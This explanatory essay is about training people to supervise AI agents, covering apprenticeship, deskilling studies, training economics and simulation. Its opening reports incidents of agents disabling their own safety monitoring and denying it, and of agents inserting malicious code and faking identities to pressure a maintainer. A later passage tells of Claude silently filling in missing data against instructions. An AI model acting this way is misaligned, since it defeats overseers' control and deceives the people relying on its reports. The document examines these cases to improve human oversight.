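AI companies and government testers have begun to publish accounts of agents that misbehaved. OpenAI had released 19 by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A new supervisor can learn from this that asking an agent what it did is an unreliable way to find out.

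The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a fuller case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was testing the hacking abilities of agents that had open internet access, with some safety filters switched off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. AISI then reviewed 122 runs across seven models, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

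In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried out the attack. The researchers replayed the scenario with some details changed, much as the Xerox technicians kept restarting their copier. In one version, they told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked no less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

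This would work well in a discussion. Before revealing the result, a teacher could ask newcomers whether telling the model about the real person would help. Many would probably say yes, and would then have to explain why they were wrong. They would also see that an agent's good answer to a question about a rule is weak evidence that it will follow the rule. The group could also discuss why the first sign of trouble came from network traffic and not from anyone reading the agents' reasoning.

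Outsiders see only the part of a case that its owner publishes. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it had seen examples, left out of the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who learned from the public version alone could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this problem by stating that, except where noted, the redacted material contained nothing else important to its conclusions. Anyone who shares a shortened case could add a similar note.

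Published incidents also tend to be dramatic. Most people who supervise agents are more likely to see cases like the fruit-fly analysis, where the agent simply used the wrong method. A team will have to write up such cases from its own work.

### What to put in a case

A useful record could be quite short. The example below writes up the invented delivery report that Ines and Tom disagreed about.

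| Part of the record | Example | Use for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Report how often each supplier delivered late this year," with the date and the agent's version | Shows what the agent had to guess |
| Trace excerpt | Thirty steps, in one of which the agent matches deliveries to suppliers by name and drops any that don't match | Gives practice at finding the important step among ordinary ones |
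| First sign of trouble | One supplier has no deliveries in the second half of the year | Suggests what to look for in other reports |
| What the reviewers thought | Tom: accept, 80% sure, totals add up. Ines: reject, a supplier is missing. | Shows how a careful person could miss the fault |
| Outcome | The supplier had changed its name and was still delivering. The agent now matches by supplier number. | Settles the disagreement |

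The record should keep the verdicts the reviewers wrote before they compared notes. A newcomer should read the task and the excerpt, decide whether to accept the report, and only then see the rest. Otherwise the newcomer learns one fact about suppliers' names and gets no practice in judging.

The collection should also include sound runs and false alarms, such as the harmless warning about date formats that Ines spent ten minutes on. If every case contains a fault, people will learn to reject everything. Someone also needs to review the old cases when the model changes. The newer Claude models that AISI tested attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had improved.

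### What can go wrong in a group

Newcomers to a group can't always learn from its experienced members. Lave and Wenger described apprentice butchers whose supermarket put them at a wrapping machine, where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat. Supervisors of agents can accidentally keep newcomers from learning if they discuss difficult runs in a private chat. Orr's technicians told stories so full of jargon that a beginner at the same table might have understood very little.

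Contu and Willmott (2003), in *Re-embedding Situatedness*, argued that popular accounts of communities of practice had lost sight of power. Managers at Xerox had plenty of power over technicians. Brand describes managers who read Orr's study as proof that technicians wasted time chatting. When the company gave some technicians two-way radios and they became more efficient, headquarters decided it could employ fewer technicians. Technicians also had to write and check Eureka tips on top of their normal work. Supervisors who find a quicker way to review an agent's work may keep it to themselves if they expect the same treatment.

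Managers can't create these groups by order alone. In *Communities of Practice*, an article in The Systems Thinker, Wenger argues that managers have to work with a community from the inside, because members must develop their own understanding of their practice. Eureka spread well in France and Canada, where respected technicians helped shape it and showed it to their colleagues. In the United States, Xerox sent field managers CDs to hand out but provided no hands-on training, and people took it up very slowly.

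Managers can make it easier for people to learn from each other, though. *On Learning and Knowledge* (Brown and Duguid, 2002) describes a service centre whose phone operators diagnosed simple faults so that the company didn't have to send a technician. Jack Whalen and his fellow researchers found two especially reliable operators. One had worked there for eight years and the other for barely four months, but she sat opposite the veteran, listened to his calls and asked him to show her what he meant. The researchers suggested rearranging the room so that all the operators could learn from each other, and having technicians come in to take some calls. The operators learned what they needed in about the time it would have taken to plan a training course, though the comparison is loose because nobody ran the course. A team supervising agents could sit together too, but that will achieve little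 if people ask an AI before they ask each other.

A close and skilled group can also teach its members to accept something dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage and decided the safety margin was large enough, and the flights continued. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged rings, the damage seemed more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers followed the rules, reporting the damage openly and taking it through formal reviews.

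On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had no data to show how much worse the cold would make things, and could say only that it was "away from goodness". NASA expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

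The same drift could happen on Ines's team. Suppose the agent drops 12 delivery records one month, and she finds that they are all duplicates. The team comes to see a few dropped records as normal. The next month the agent drops 60, which doesn't seem very different from 12, and by the end of the year nobody questions 578. The team could prevent this by writing down, the first time, why the dropped records were acceptable and how many would be too many. It could also ask someone from another team to review a few reports each month, since an outsider won't have got used to the dropped records. And a reviewer who feels uneasy about a report but can't yet explain why should be able to hold it for a day while someone else checks it.

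## What happens when agents do the juniors' work?

Tom could learn from Ines because their employer had hired him. An employer whose agents already do the simple work has less reason to hire newcomers, and those it does hire may spend their days passing tasks to agents instead of learning to do them.

In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, some of its staff described the problem, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skill, but people who leave the coding to Claude get less practice at it. One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing coding skill itself. Another said that people who hunt for a bug by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learn how the system works along the way. They miss that learning when Claude takes them straight to the cause.

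Some juniors were also asking their seniors less. One person estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how they worked with colleagues. Where juniors do stop asking, seniors also lose a way to see what the juniors have misunderstood.

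### Learning a skill with AI, and keeping one

These are impressions, but Anthropic also tested the effect on learning in a randomised trial, published in 2026. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that juggle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant open beside their code, and it could write the correct answer if asked. The other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

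The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to supervision. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned from fixing these on their own.

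How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Anthropic watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
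| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished slightly faster. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the curious or more able ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The loss might be larger with agents that run the code and fix their own errors, because they leave the user even less to work out.

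People who already have a skill may lose some of it too. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four clinics had introduced an AI system that helps spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after.

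The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Catrinescu also notes that three months is too short for a doctor to hear about most missed growths, and that doctors might become careful again once they did. Because the drop was so quick and the doctors so experienced, it could reflect reduced effort more than lost skill.

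### When AI helps people learn

Other novices have become better at doing a job alone after working with AI. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with medical students in China who had no training in reading scans. In the first, 336 students heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In half of the workshops, the teaching material included an AI system's highlighting, measurements and estimate of the chance of cancer. The students then judged 30 chest scans, half of them with the AI's input and half without.

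| Average accuracy | Judged the scans alone | Judged the scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 68% | 75% |
| Workshop with AI | 71% | 81% |

The second experiment, with 240 other students, is the better test of learning because everyone judged the last 15 scans alone. Students who had seen no AI input got 78% of these right, those who had seen simplified AI input in the workshop got 82%, and those who had used AI on the first 15 scans got 88%.

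The results on missed cancers are less encouraging. In the first experiment, students who had AI in only one phase raised fewer false alarms than those with no AI, but also missed more real cancers. Even the best group got 81% of the scans right, slightly fewer than the AI system by itself, which got 83%. The experiments were short, and He and colleagues don't know how long the gains would last.

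The coding trial and the lung-cancer experiments probably had different results because the coding assistant could finish the task, whereas the medical students got a probability and had to decide for themselves. A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, also described by Catrinescu, supports this explanation. Nearly a thousand pupils used one of two versions of the same AI model, or none. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the unrestricted version did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse in an exam without it. Pupils whose version withheld solutions and prompted them to work did 127% better in practice and no worse in the exam.

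Supervising an agent could therefore teach a junior a lot or very little. A junior who must decide whether to accept each report, and can ask the AI to explain any step, is in a similar position to the medical students. A junior who forwards a report because it looks finished is closer to the engineers who had the assistant write everything.

### Who pays for a junior?

Juniors have traditionally covered much of the cost of their training by doing useful work. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts, as the economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Firms want to recover the cost of training while it is still under way because, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out, a rival can hire away someone who has learned a skill that is useful anywhere.

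The invented figures below compare what a junior analyst is worth to an employer with what the junior costs, including the senior's time.

| One year of a junior analyst (invented figures) | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of routine work | £45,000 | £5,000 |
| Value of harder work | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| Junior's pay | −£40,000 | −£40,000 |
| Senior's time: 150 hours at £80 | −£12,000 | −£12,000 |
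| Gain or loss to the employer | +£3,000 | −£27,000 |

The junior still does the routine work just as well, but the employer can now get it from an agent for £5,000. The agent also helps the junior do twice as much of the harder work, but that is still less than the £47,000 worth the employer would need to break even.

The employer could treat the loss as an investment. If training takes two years, it costs £54,000. If the trained analyst then produces £15,000 a year more than their pay, the employer gets its money back in just over three and a half years. But a rival that has spent nothing on training can offer the analyst £10,000 a year more and still gain £5,000 a year.

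Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), work out when such training remains worthwhile. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains their model in terms of a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor, which is how much a junior must know before they can do anything that AI can't do alone. It may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. Training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who can only just outperform AI.

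A simplified version of the reasoning shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the junior has no savings and can leave at any time to earn what their work is worth. The senior keeps all of the junior's output and teaches them in return, a little at a time. At an interest rate of 10%, the right to earn £30,000 every year is worth £300,000. A junior who gives up £30,000 by staying another year needs that £300,000 to grow by £30,000, so the senior must teach them enough each year to raise their output by 10%. Later years bring more output, but the senior discounts them at the same 10%, so every year of training is worth the same in today's money. The senior's total gain is the junior's starting annual output multiplied by the number of years of training.

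Suppose a fully trained person produces £100,000 a year. If the junior starts out producing £20,000 a year, training lasts 16 years and the senior gains about £322,000. If the junior starts at £50,000, training lasts seven years and the senior gains about £347,000. The senior gains the most, about £368,000 over ten years of training, by teaching the junior enough at the outset to produce about £37,000 a year (£100,000 divided by *e*).

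If AI alone can do work worth £20,000, this plan doesn't change, because the junior would already start above that level. If AI can do work worth £80,000, the junior has to start at that level, training shortens to about two years, and the senior's gain falls by half, to £179,000. At some point, the gain no longer covers the cost of finding and teaching a junior.

Real juniors earn wages and few would wait ten years, so the threshold is more useful for thinking about the problem than as a target. No one seems to have measured the ratio for people who supervise agents, and both of its parts change whenever the models improve.

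Ide describes a loss that employment figures wouldn't show. In his model, novices become as skilled as their mentors, and automation can reduce growth even if just as many juniors have jobs. Suppose the best expert in a field has a skill of 10 and needs four novices. After automation she needs only two, and the other two go to an expert with a skill of 6, who previously couldn't hire anyone. All four still have jobs, and output rises at first because more experts are producing. But the average skill of the next generation is 8 instead of 10, and that generation will train the one after it.

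Automation could instead let the best experts take on more novices, if it saves them enough time to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, though there is little direct evidence of who juniors now work with beyond anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. An employer that hires fewer juniors could reduce this kind of loss by placing those it does hire with its best supervisors.

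### When checking isn't worth the trouble

A junior with a job still has to decide how carefully to check an agent's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who is bad at spotting errors gains less from checking, so they may reasonably check less and delegate anyway.

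Suppose an agent gets a quarter of its tasks wrong, the worker loses an hour to each uncaught error, and a check takes ten minutes. Someone who catches 70% of the errors saves an average of 10.5 minutes per check, so checking is just worth it. Someone who catches 65% saves 9.75 minutes and is better off not checking. The first worker passes on faulty work 7.5% of the time and the second 25% of the time, although their abilities barely differ. If the employer loses a whole day to each uncaught error, it would want both workers to check.

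The workers in the model make sensible choices given how an error would affect them personally; they aren't lazy and don't trust the AI too much. Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer, because it leads them to delegate when they shouldn't.

The model treats each task separately and assumes that workers don't improve. In practice, a junior who stops checking because they are bad at it also stops practising. That is a reason to require juniors to check even when their checks don't yet save any time.

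Experiments suggest that the effect depends on the work. *The verification divide*, an online lesson on using AI, describes a randomised trial that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Revenue and profit grew by about 15% at the stronger businesses but fell by about 10% at the weaker ones, apparently because the weaker businesses' owners couldn't tell which advice was bad. But in three company trials with 4,867 software developers, AI increased the number of tasks completed by about 26%, and the less experienced developers gained the most. When code fails, it often fails quickly, whereas the effects of bad business advice may take months to show. The number of completed tasks is also weak evidence of whether the developers could find a hidden fault.

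### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) draws on US payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

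Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment of young people fell in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing textbook knowledge and making experience more valuable.

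However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys.

Others doubt that AI explains much of it. Catrinescu cites the OECD, which found that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and the European Central Bank, which blames a cooling economy. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, mentioned a recent paper that points to remote work, and agreed that a hiring boom in the same jobs in 2021 makes the figures hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after allowing for remote work, so remote work probably doesn't explain all of it.

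In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw only "potential weakness in early graduate employment in some industries", according to Fortune (2026). He later told the magazine Reason that Anthropic was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* goes further than that remark. In June, Clark described a "barbell", with more senior hires at one end and young people who have grown up with AI at the other. He said in a podcast, transcribed as The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, that some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before.

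Not every employer is cutting back. Catrinescu reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly so that it would have senior staff later. An employer that hires too few juniors may not notice the problem for years. In Catrinescu's simulation, a typical firm saves money immediately but doesn't run short of senior staff until 2032. That date depends heavily on her assumptions, but some delay is likely because people take years to train.

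### Will anyone need the skill?

Perhaps some of these skills aren't worth saving. One engineer at Anthropic admitted that their software engineering skills were getting worse but added, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another thought getting rusty was a worry only if coding would one day go back to how it used to be. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand. Most no longer know how, but they still write good software.

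They could stop thinking about memory because newer programming languages handle it reliably. An agent also has to guess what its user wants, and can guess wrong. McCrory told the podcast about asking Claude to download economic data for an analysis. Claude couldn't get the figures from before 2019, so it filled them in from what it remembered, which he had repeatedly told it not to do, and didn't tell him. He said someone without the tacit knowledge to ask whether the results were plausible might not have caught it.

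McCrory needed to know what economic data should look like, but he didn't need to be able to write the download script from memory. A supervisor can probably do without the scripting skill, but not without the knowledge of the data. But people often gain that knowledge by spending years downloading and cleaning data.

A more radical reply is that human supervision is temporary. Clark said in June that he hadn't expected AI to have "functionally automated all of coding by now". Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024, and nobody can read all of that closely. Agents already review other agents' work, and human reviewers don't set a high standard, since most participants in Anthropic's test of approval requests let a dangerous command through. If a reviewing agent catches nearly everything a person would, and more, then training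 people to do the same job wastes their time.

This is convincing for checks with a clear right answer, such as whether a command deletes files. Working out where a long task went wrong is harder. *The verification divide* cites a July 2026 test in which AI models had to find the step where an agent's run failed. The best model found it 73.9% of the time in text tasks, but only about half the time in long runs. Newer models may do better. The lesson gives no figure for people on the same runs, and they might have done worse.

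Even if reviewing agents are usually better than people, someone has to find out whether they are good enough for a particular job. That takes people who can judge at least a sample of the work independently, since two agents may miss the same errors. Keeping some people in training also limits the employer's risk. If they aren't needed, the employer has wasted a few salaries, but if it stops training people and the reviewing agents prove inadequate, it may need years to recover. This doesn't justify training as many people as before, or training them in checks that agents already do better. An employer could give people and reviewing agents the same runs to review, see what the people catch that the agents miss, and concentrate training there.

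### What an employer can do

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand that they know Claude could do, to stay sharp. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites similar guidance from the US aviation regulator, which urges airlines to preserve opportunities for manual flying. The paper proposes that software teams set aside small, clear tasks for juniors, followed by larger ones that the juniors define themselves.

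Catrinescu would instead reserve for juniors the tasks that AI can't do. Her model assumes that practice on tasks AI can already do gives juniors only a fluency that the AI supplies anyway. To become senior, they have to work unaided on what it can't do and be answerable for the result. Those are the hardest tasks a firm has, so the quality of the work will suffer at first. Her assumption about practice may undervalue easy work for someone who will supervise agents, because a person who has averaged the fruit-fly speeds by hand knows where an agent could take a shortcut.

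Tom could do both. In his first month he could build one delivery report by hand, which might take a day. Later, with Ines nearby, he could handle a supplier dispute that the agent can't resolve. No one knows how much of this is enough. The Polish doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so a little unaided work may not protect a skill.

A cheaper remedy is to have juniors attempt a task before they see the AI's answer. Brookings argues that today's experts developed their judgment by working through cases unaided and making mistakes. People may not choose to work through a case themselves once an answer is in front of them. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, described by Catrinescu, 35% of people without AI declined to answer a set of hard questions. When AI advice appeared automatically, only 1% declined, even though the researchers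 had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. The researchers didn't test whether answering first would have helped, but it would at least make people use their own judgment.

The attempt can be short. Before opening a report, Tom could write down how he would calculate the late rate and roughly what he expects it to be. If he had written 9%, last quarter's figure, the agent's 6.0% would have needed an explanation, and he might have found the 578 missing deliveries himself.

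Paying seniors to teach deals with only part of the problem. In the invented figures, the senior's time costs £12,000 and the employer loses £27,000, so even free teaching would leave a loss of £15,000. Payment would help more where the junior already has a job and the senior is too busy to teach. But an employer can count hours of teaching much more easily than it can tell whether the senior passed on anything useful. It might therefore do better to reward seniors for how well their juniors come to judge an agent's work.

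Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could cover the rest of the loss by accepting lower pay for a longer period after their training, or that governments could offer grants or loans. Rayo thinks it more reasonable for universities to teach general principles well enough that graduates start out more capable than AI alone.

Employers could also make supervising agents the junior's job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career in which workers start by answering customers, move on to difficult calls, and then check the AI's work, design its conversations and supervise operations. It leaves open whether firms will pay for this. In the invented example, a junior who took over about seven hours of the senior's own reviewing each week would save roughly £27,000 a year, enough to cover the loss. But the senior saves that time only once the junior's checks are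 good enough that she doesn't have to repeat them.

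## Can formal training replace apprenticeship in other trades?

A junior is expensive partly because a senior has to teach them. Formal training, meaning planned instruction away from live work, could take over some of that teaching, and one course can serve many learners. In a few weeks, it might also show newcomers faults that they would take years to encounter at work. Nobody seems to have compared a course with an apprenticeship for people who supervise AI agents, but nurses, pilots and military technicians have tried replacing real work with practice.

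### Nursing students who saw fewer patients

American nursing students learn partly by caring for real patients under an instructor's supervision. Each state's nursing board decides how much of this time a school may replace with simulation, and the boards' national council ran a randomised trial to inform those decisions. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) followed 847 students who started at ten schools in autumn 2011. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three groups for the whole two-year programme. One group spent at most 10% of its clinical hours in simulation, another 25%, and the third 50%.

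In a typical simulation, two students nursed a computerised manikin or an actor, a third played a relative, and the rest of the group watched. A teacher trained in the method then led a discussion of what the two nurses had done and why. A student often played the nurse for only 15 to 30 minutes a day, so much of the learning must have come from watching and discussion.

The 666 students who finished did about equally well in all three groups. On the final test of nursing knowledge, they averaged 69.1% with the least simulation, 69.5% with a quarter and 70.1% with half. The nurses and instructors who supervised them at the end rated their readiness for work at 8.2, 8.3 and 8.3 out of ten. The groups didn't differ significantly in their pass rates on the licensing exam, or in how their managers rated them six weeks, three months and six months into their first jobs.

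The ratings are weaker evidence than the test scores. The raters knew which group each student had been in, and they returned ratings for only about 460 of the 666 students. Some students had to hand the form to their supervisor, and weaker students may not have done so. In the half-simulation group, 19% of students withdrew from the study, compared with 9% in the group with the least simulation. If the students who left were those who benefited least from simulation, the remaining students' results would overstate how well it works.

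One result did favour training with real patients. Six months after starting work, 21% of the graduates with the least simulation had served as charge nurse (running a ward for a shift), compared with 5% of those with the most. Hayden and colleagues couldn't allow for differences between workplaces, and a study that makes so many comparisons will find some differences by chance. But employers may have noticed something the rating forms didn't cover. The half-simulation group rated their own abilities higher than the other students rated theirs, although their supervisors saw no difference.

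Still, this is strong evidence that good simulation can replace up to half of a beginner's supervised practice. It doesn't show that simulation can replace the other half, because every student cared for real patients in each of the seven core courses.

### How much real practice does a simulator save?

In the nursing trial, an hour of simulation replaced an hour with patients, but simulation does not always replace real practice hour for hour. Flight training researchers measure this with the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the flight hours saved divided by the simulator hours spent.

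Suppose students normally need 50 hours in an aircraft to pass their flying test, and ten hours in a simulator reduce this to 42. The simulator saved eight hours of flying, so the ratio is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Now suppose 30 simulator hours reduce it to 36. The ratio for all 30 hours is 14 ÷ 30, or about 0.47, but it is much lower for the last 20 hours, which saved only six hours of flying (6 ÷ 20, or 0.3).

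Whether those last simulator hours are worth buying depends on the prices of simulator and flying time. If an hour costs £60 in the simulator and £150 in the aircraft, a simulator hour pays for itself when it saves at least 0.4 of a flying hour (60 ÷ 150). The first ten hours easily save that much. The last 20 cost £1,200 and save £900 of flying, so the school loses £300 on them. A school that looked only at the average saving of 0.47 would wrongly conclude that all 30 hours were good value, because the average is above 0.4.

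Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, found the same pattern among beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer while learning to fly a small aeroplane. An hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aeroplane. The last column applies these prices to the average hours.

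| Hours in the trainer | Average flying hours to pass | Flying hours saved per extra trainer hour | Total cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

Each of the first three hours in the trainer saved more than an hour and a half of flying. This is possible because a student in a trainer can repeat the difficult part of a flight without flying back to where it starts. At these prices, a trainer hour had to save at least 0.73 of a flying hour to cover its cost, and Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that it stopped doing so between the fourth and fifth hours. A student who spent 11 hours in the trainer cost slightly more to train than one who never used it.

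The averages include only the 46 of 65 students who passed. The pass rate was 93% in the three-hour group and 59% in the 11-hour group, though in groups of this size a difference that large could easily be due to chance. Safety is also a reason to use a simulator, in addition to cost, because it would be dangerous for a beginner to practise an engine fire in the air.

The people running the trainer may matter as well. In a similar 1969 study, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about seven in 1972. Povenmire and Roscoe recalled that the trainers were new in 1969 and the instructors liked them, but by 1972 the machines often broke down and the instructors had less patience with them. The difference in hours saved could also be chance. Rantanen and Talleur reviewed 19 studies from 56 years in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased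 flight trainers* and still found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use such devices.

Borrowing a ratio from flying for people who supervise agents would therefore be a mistake. An institution could measure its own ratio by giving newcomers different amounts of practice on recorded runs, then counting how many hours each must review beside an expert to reach the same standard.

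Practising alone could be worthwhile even if it is fairly inefficient, because it uses so little of the expert's time. In the invented example of the supermarket team, suppose Tom's time costs £20 an hour and Ines's costs £80. An hour of practice alone then costs £20, and an hour together costs £100. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the cases, practising alone breaks even if each hour saves 12 minutes with Ines.

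### Rare faults on demand

Two American military projects tried to do more than save time. They aimed to give beginners skill that usually takes years to acquire.

Sherlock was a computer tutor for Air Force technicians who maintained the electronics of F-15 fighters. They tested aircraft parts on a large test station, which could itself break down. The station's hardest faults were rare, so a technician could work for years without tracing many of them. Sherlock let technicians practise on simulated faults and gave them hints when they got stuck.

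In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 41 apprentice and more experienced airmen into two groups. One group used Sherlock for an hour and a half to two hours a day, and the other spent that time in ordinary on-the-job training under senior team leaders. The Sherlock group then did better on both a spoken and a written test of troubleshooting. In tests of an earlier version of Sherlock, the gains lasted at least six months.

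*Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* (Parker) describes a field test at two F-15 wings, where airmen spent an average of 20 hours with the Sherlock tutor. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) cites evaluations in which 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved people's handling of difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

This experiment comes close to comparing formal training directly with apprenticeship, and formal training did better. But the airmen in the workshop could learn only from whatever broke that week, while those in formal training could work through one hard fault after another. The experiment doesn't show how the workshop airmen would have done if the team leaders had spent the same hours teaching them from a collection of hard faults.

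Fletcher and Morrison's report evaluates the Digital Tutor, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built to train Navy recruits as computer technicians. The designers first auditioned experts by having each teach a student for half an hour, and chose 24 who were good at both the subject and tutoring. These experts taught a 16-week course in recorded one-to-one sessions. Tutors and engineers then went through the recordings together and turned the teaching into software. Recruiting the experts and running the human-taught course took about half of the project's money.

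The finished tutor explained a concept, then gave students problems to solve on the same software that ships used. It tracked what they did but rarely gave them answers or direct hints. It asked why a step had or hadn't worked, and it questioned right answers as well as wrong ones. Students who learned quickly got harder problems instead of finishing early.

In the final evaluation, Fletcher and Morrison compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor course with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who had spent an average of 9.6 years in the fleet. The Navy had picked the experienced technicians for their skill. Working in teams of three over two and a half days, the Digital Tutor graduates solved about twice as many troubleshooting problems as the experienced technicians. They also took fewer unnecessary steps and did less damage.

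Their lead in troubleshooting scores was 4.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary within a group, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. The lead over the classroom graduates was 8.0 standard deviations.

The exception was computer security, where the experienced technicians scored about one standard deviation higher than the Digital Tutor graduates, though with so few teams this could be chance. The project had not found a suitable expert tutor for security, so the course taught much of it by lecture. Fletcher and Morrison think this may explain the poor result. If so, a computer course achieves little unless it builds on how an expert teaches.

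There are reasons to be cautious about the other results. The groups were small, and the Digital Tutor graduates had just spent 16 weeks on the kind of problem the test used. Years at sea may also have taught the experienced technicians less than one would expect. Each year the fleet sent about 5,000 problems that its own technicians couldn't solve to civilian experts on shore, so the technicians at sea may often have missed the most instructive work. The trial showed that intensive practice can beat years of ordinary experience, but it didn't compare the course with 16 weeks of well-taught apprenticeship on a ship.

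A later version of the course offers some evidence beyond test results. Ninety-seven military veterans, most of them unemployed and few with computing experience, took it over 18 weeks. Six months after graduation, all but one of those who had looked for computing jobs had found them, at a median salary of $73,000. There was no comparison group, but the employers had no stake in the tutor's success.

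### Seeing how experts would decide

Troubleshooting usually ends with a working machine, so a computer can check whether the student succeeded. Much of an agent supervisor's work has no such clear test of success. For example, two experts might disagree about whether to accept a report, and both have sensible reasons.

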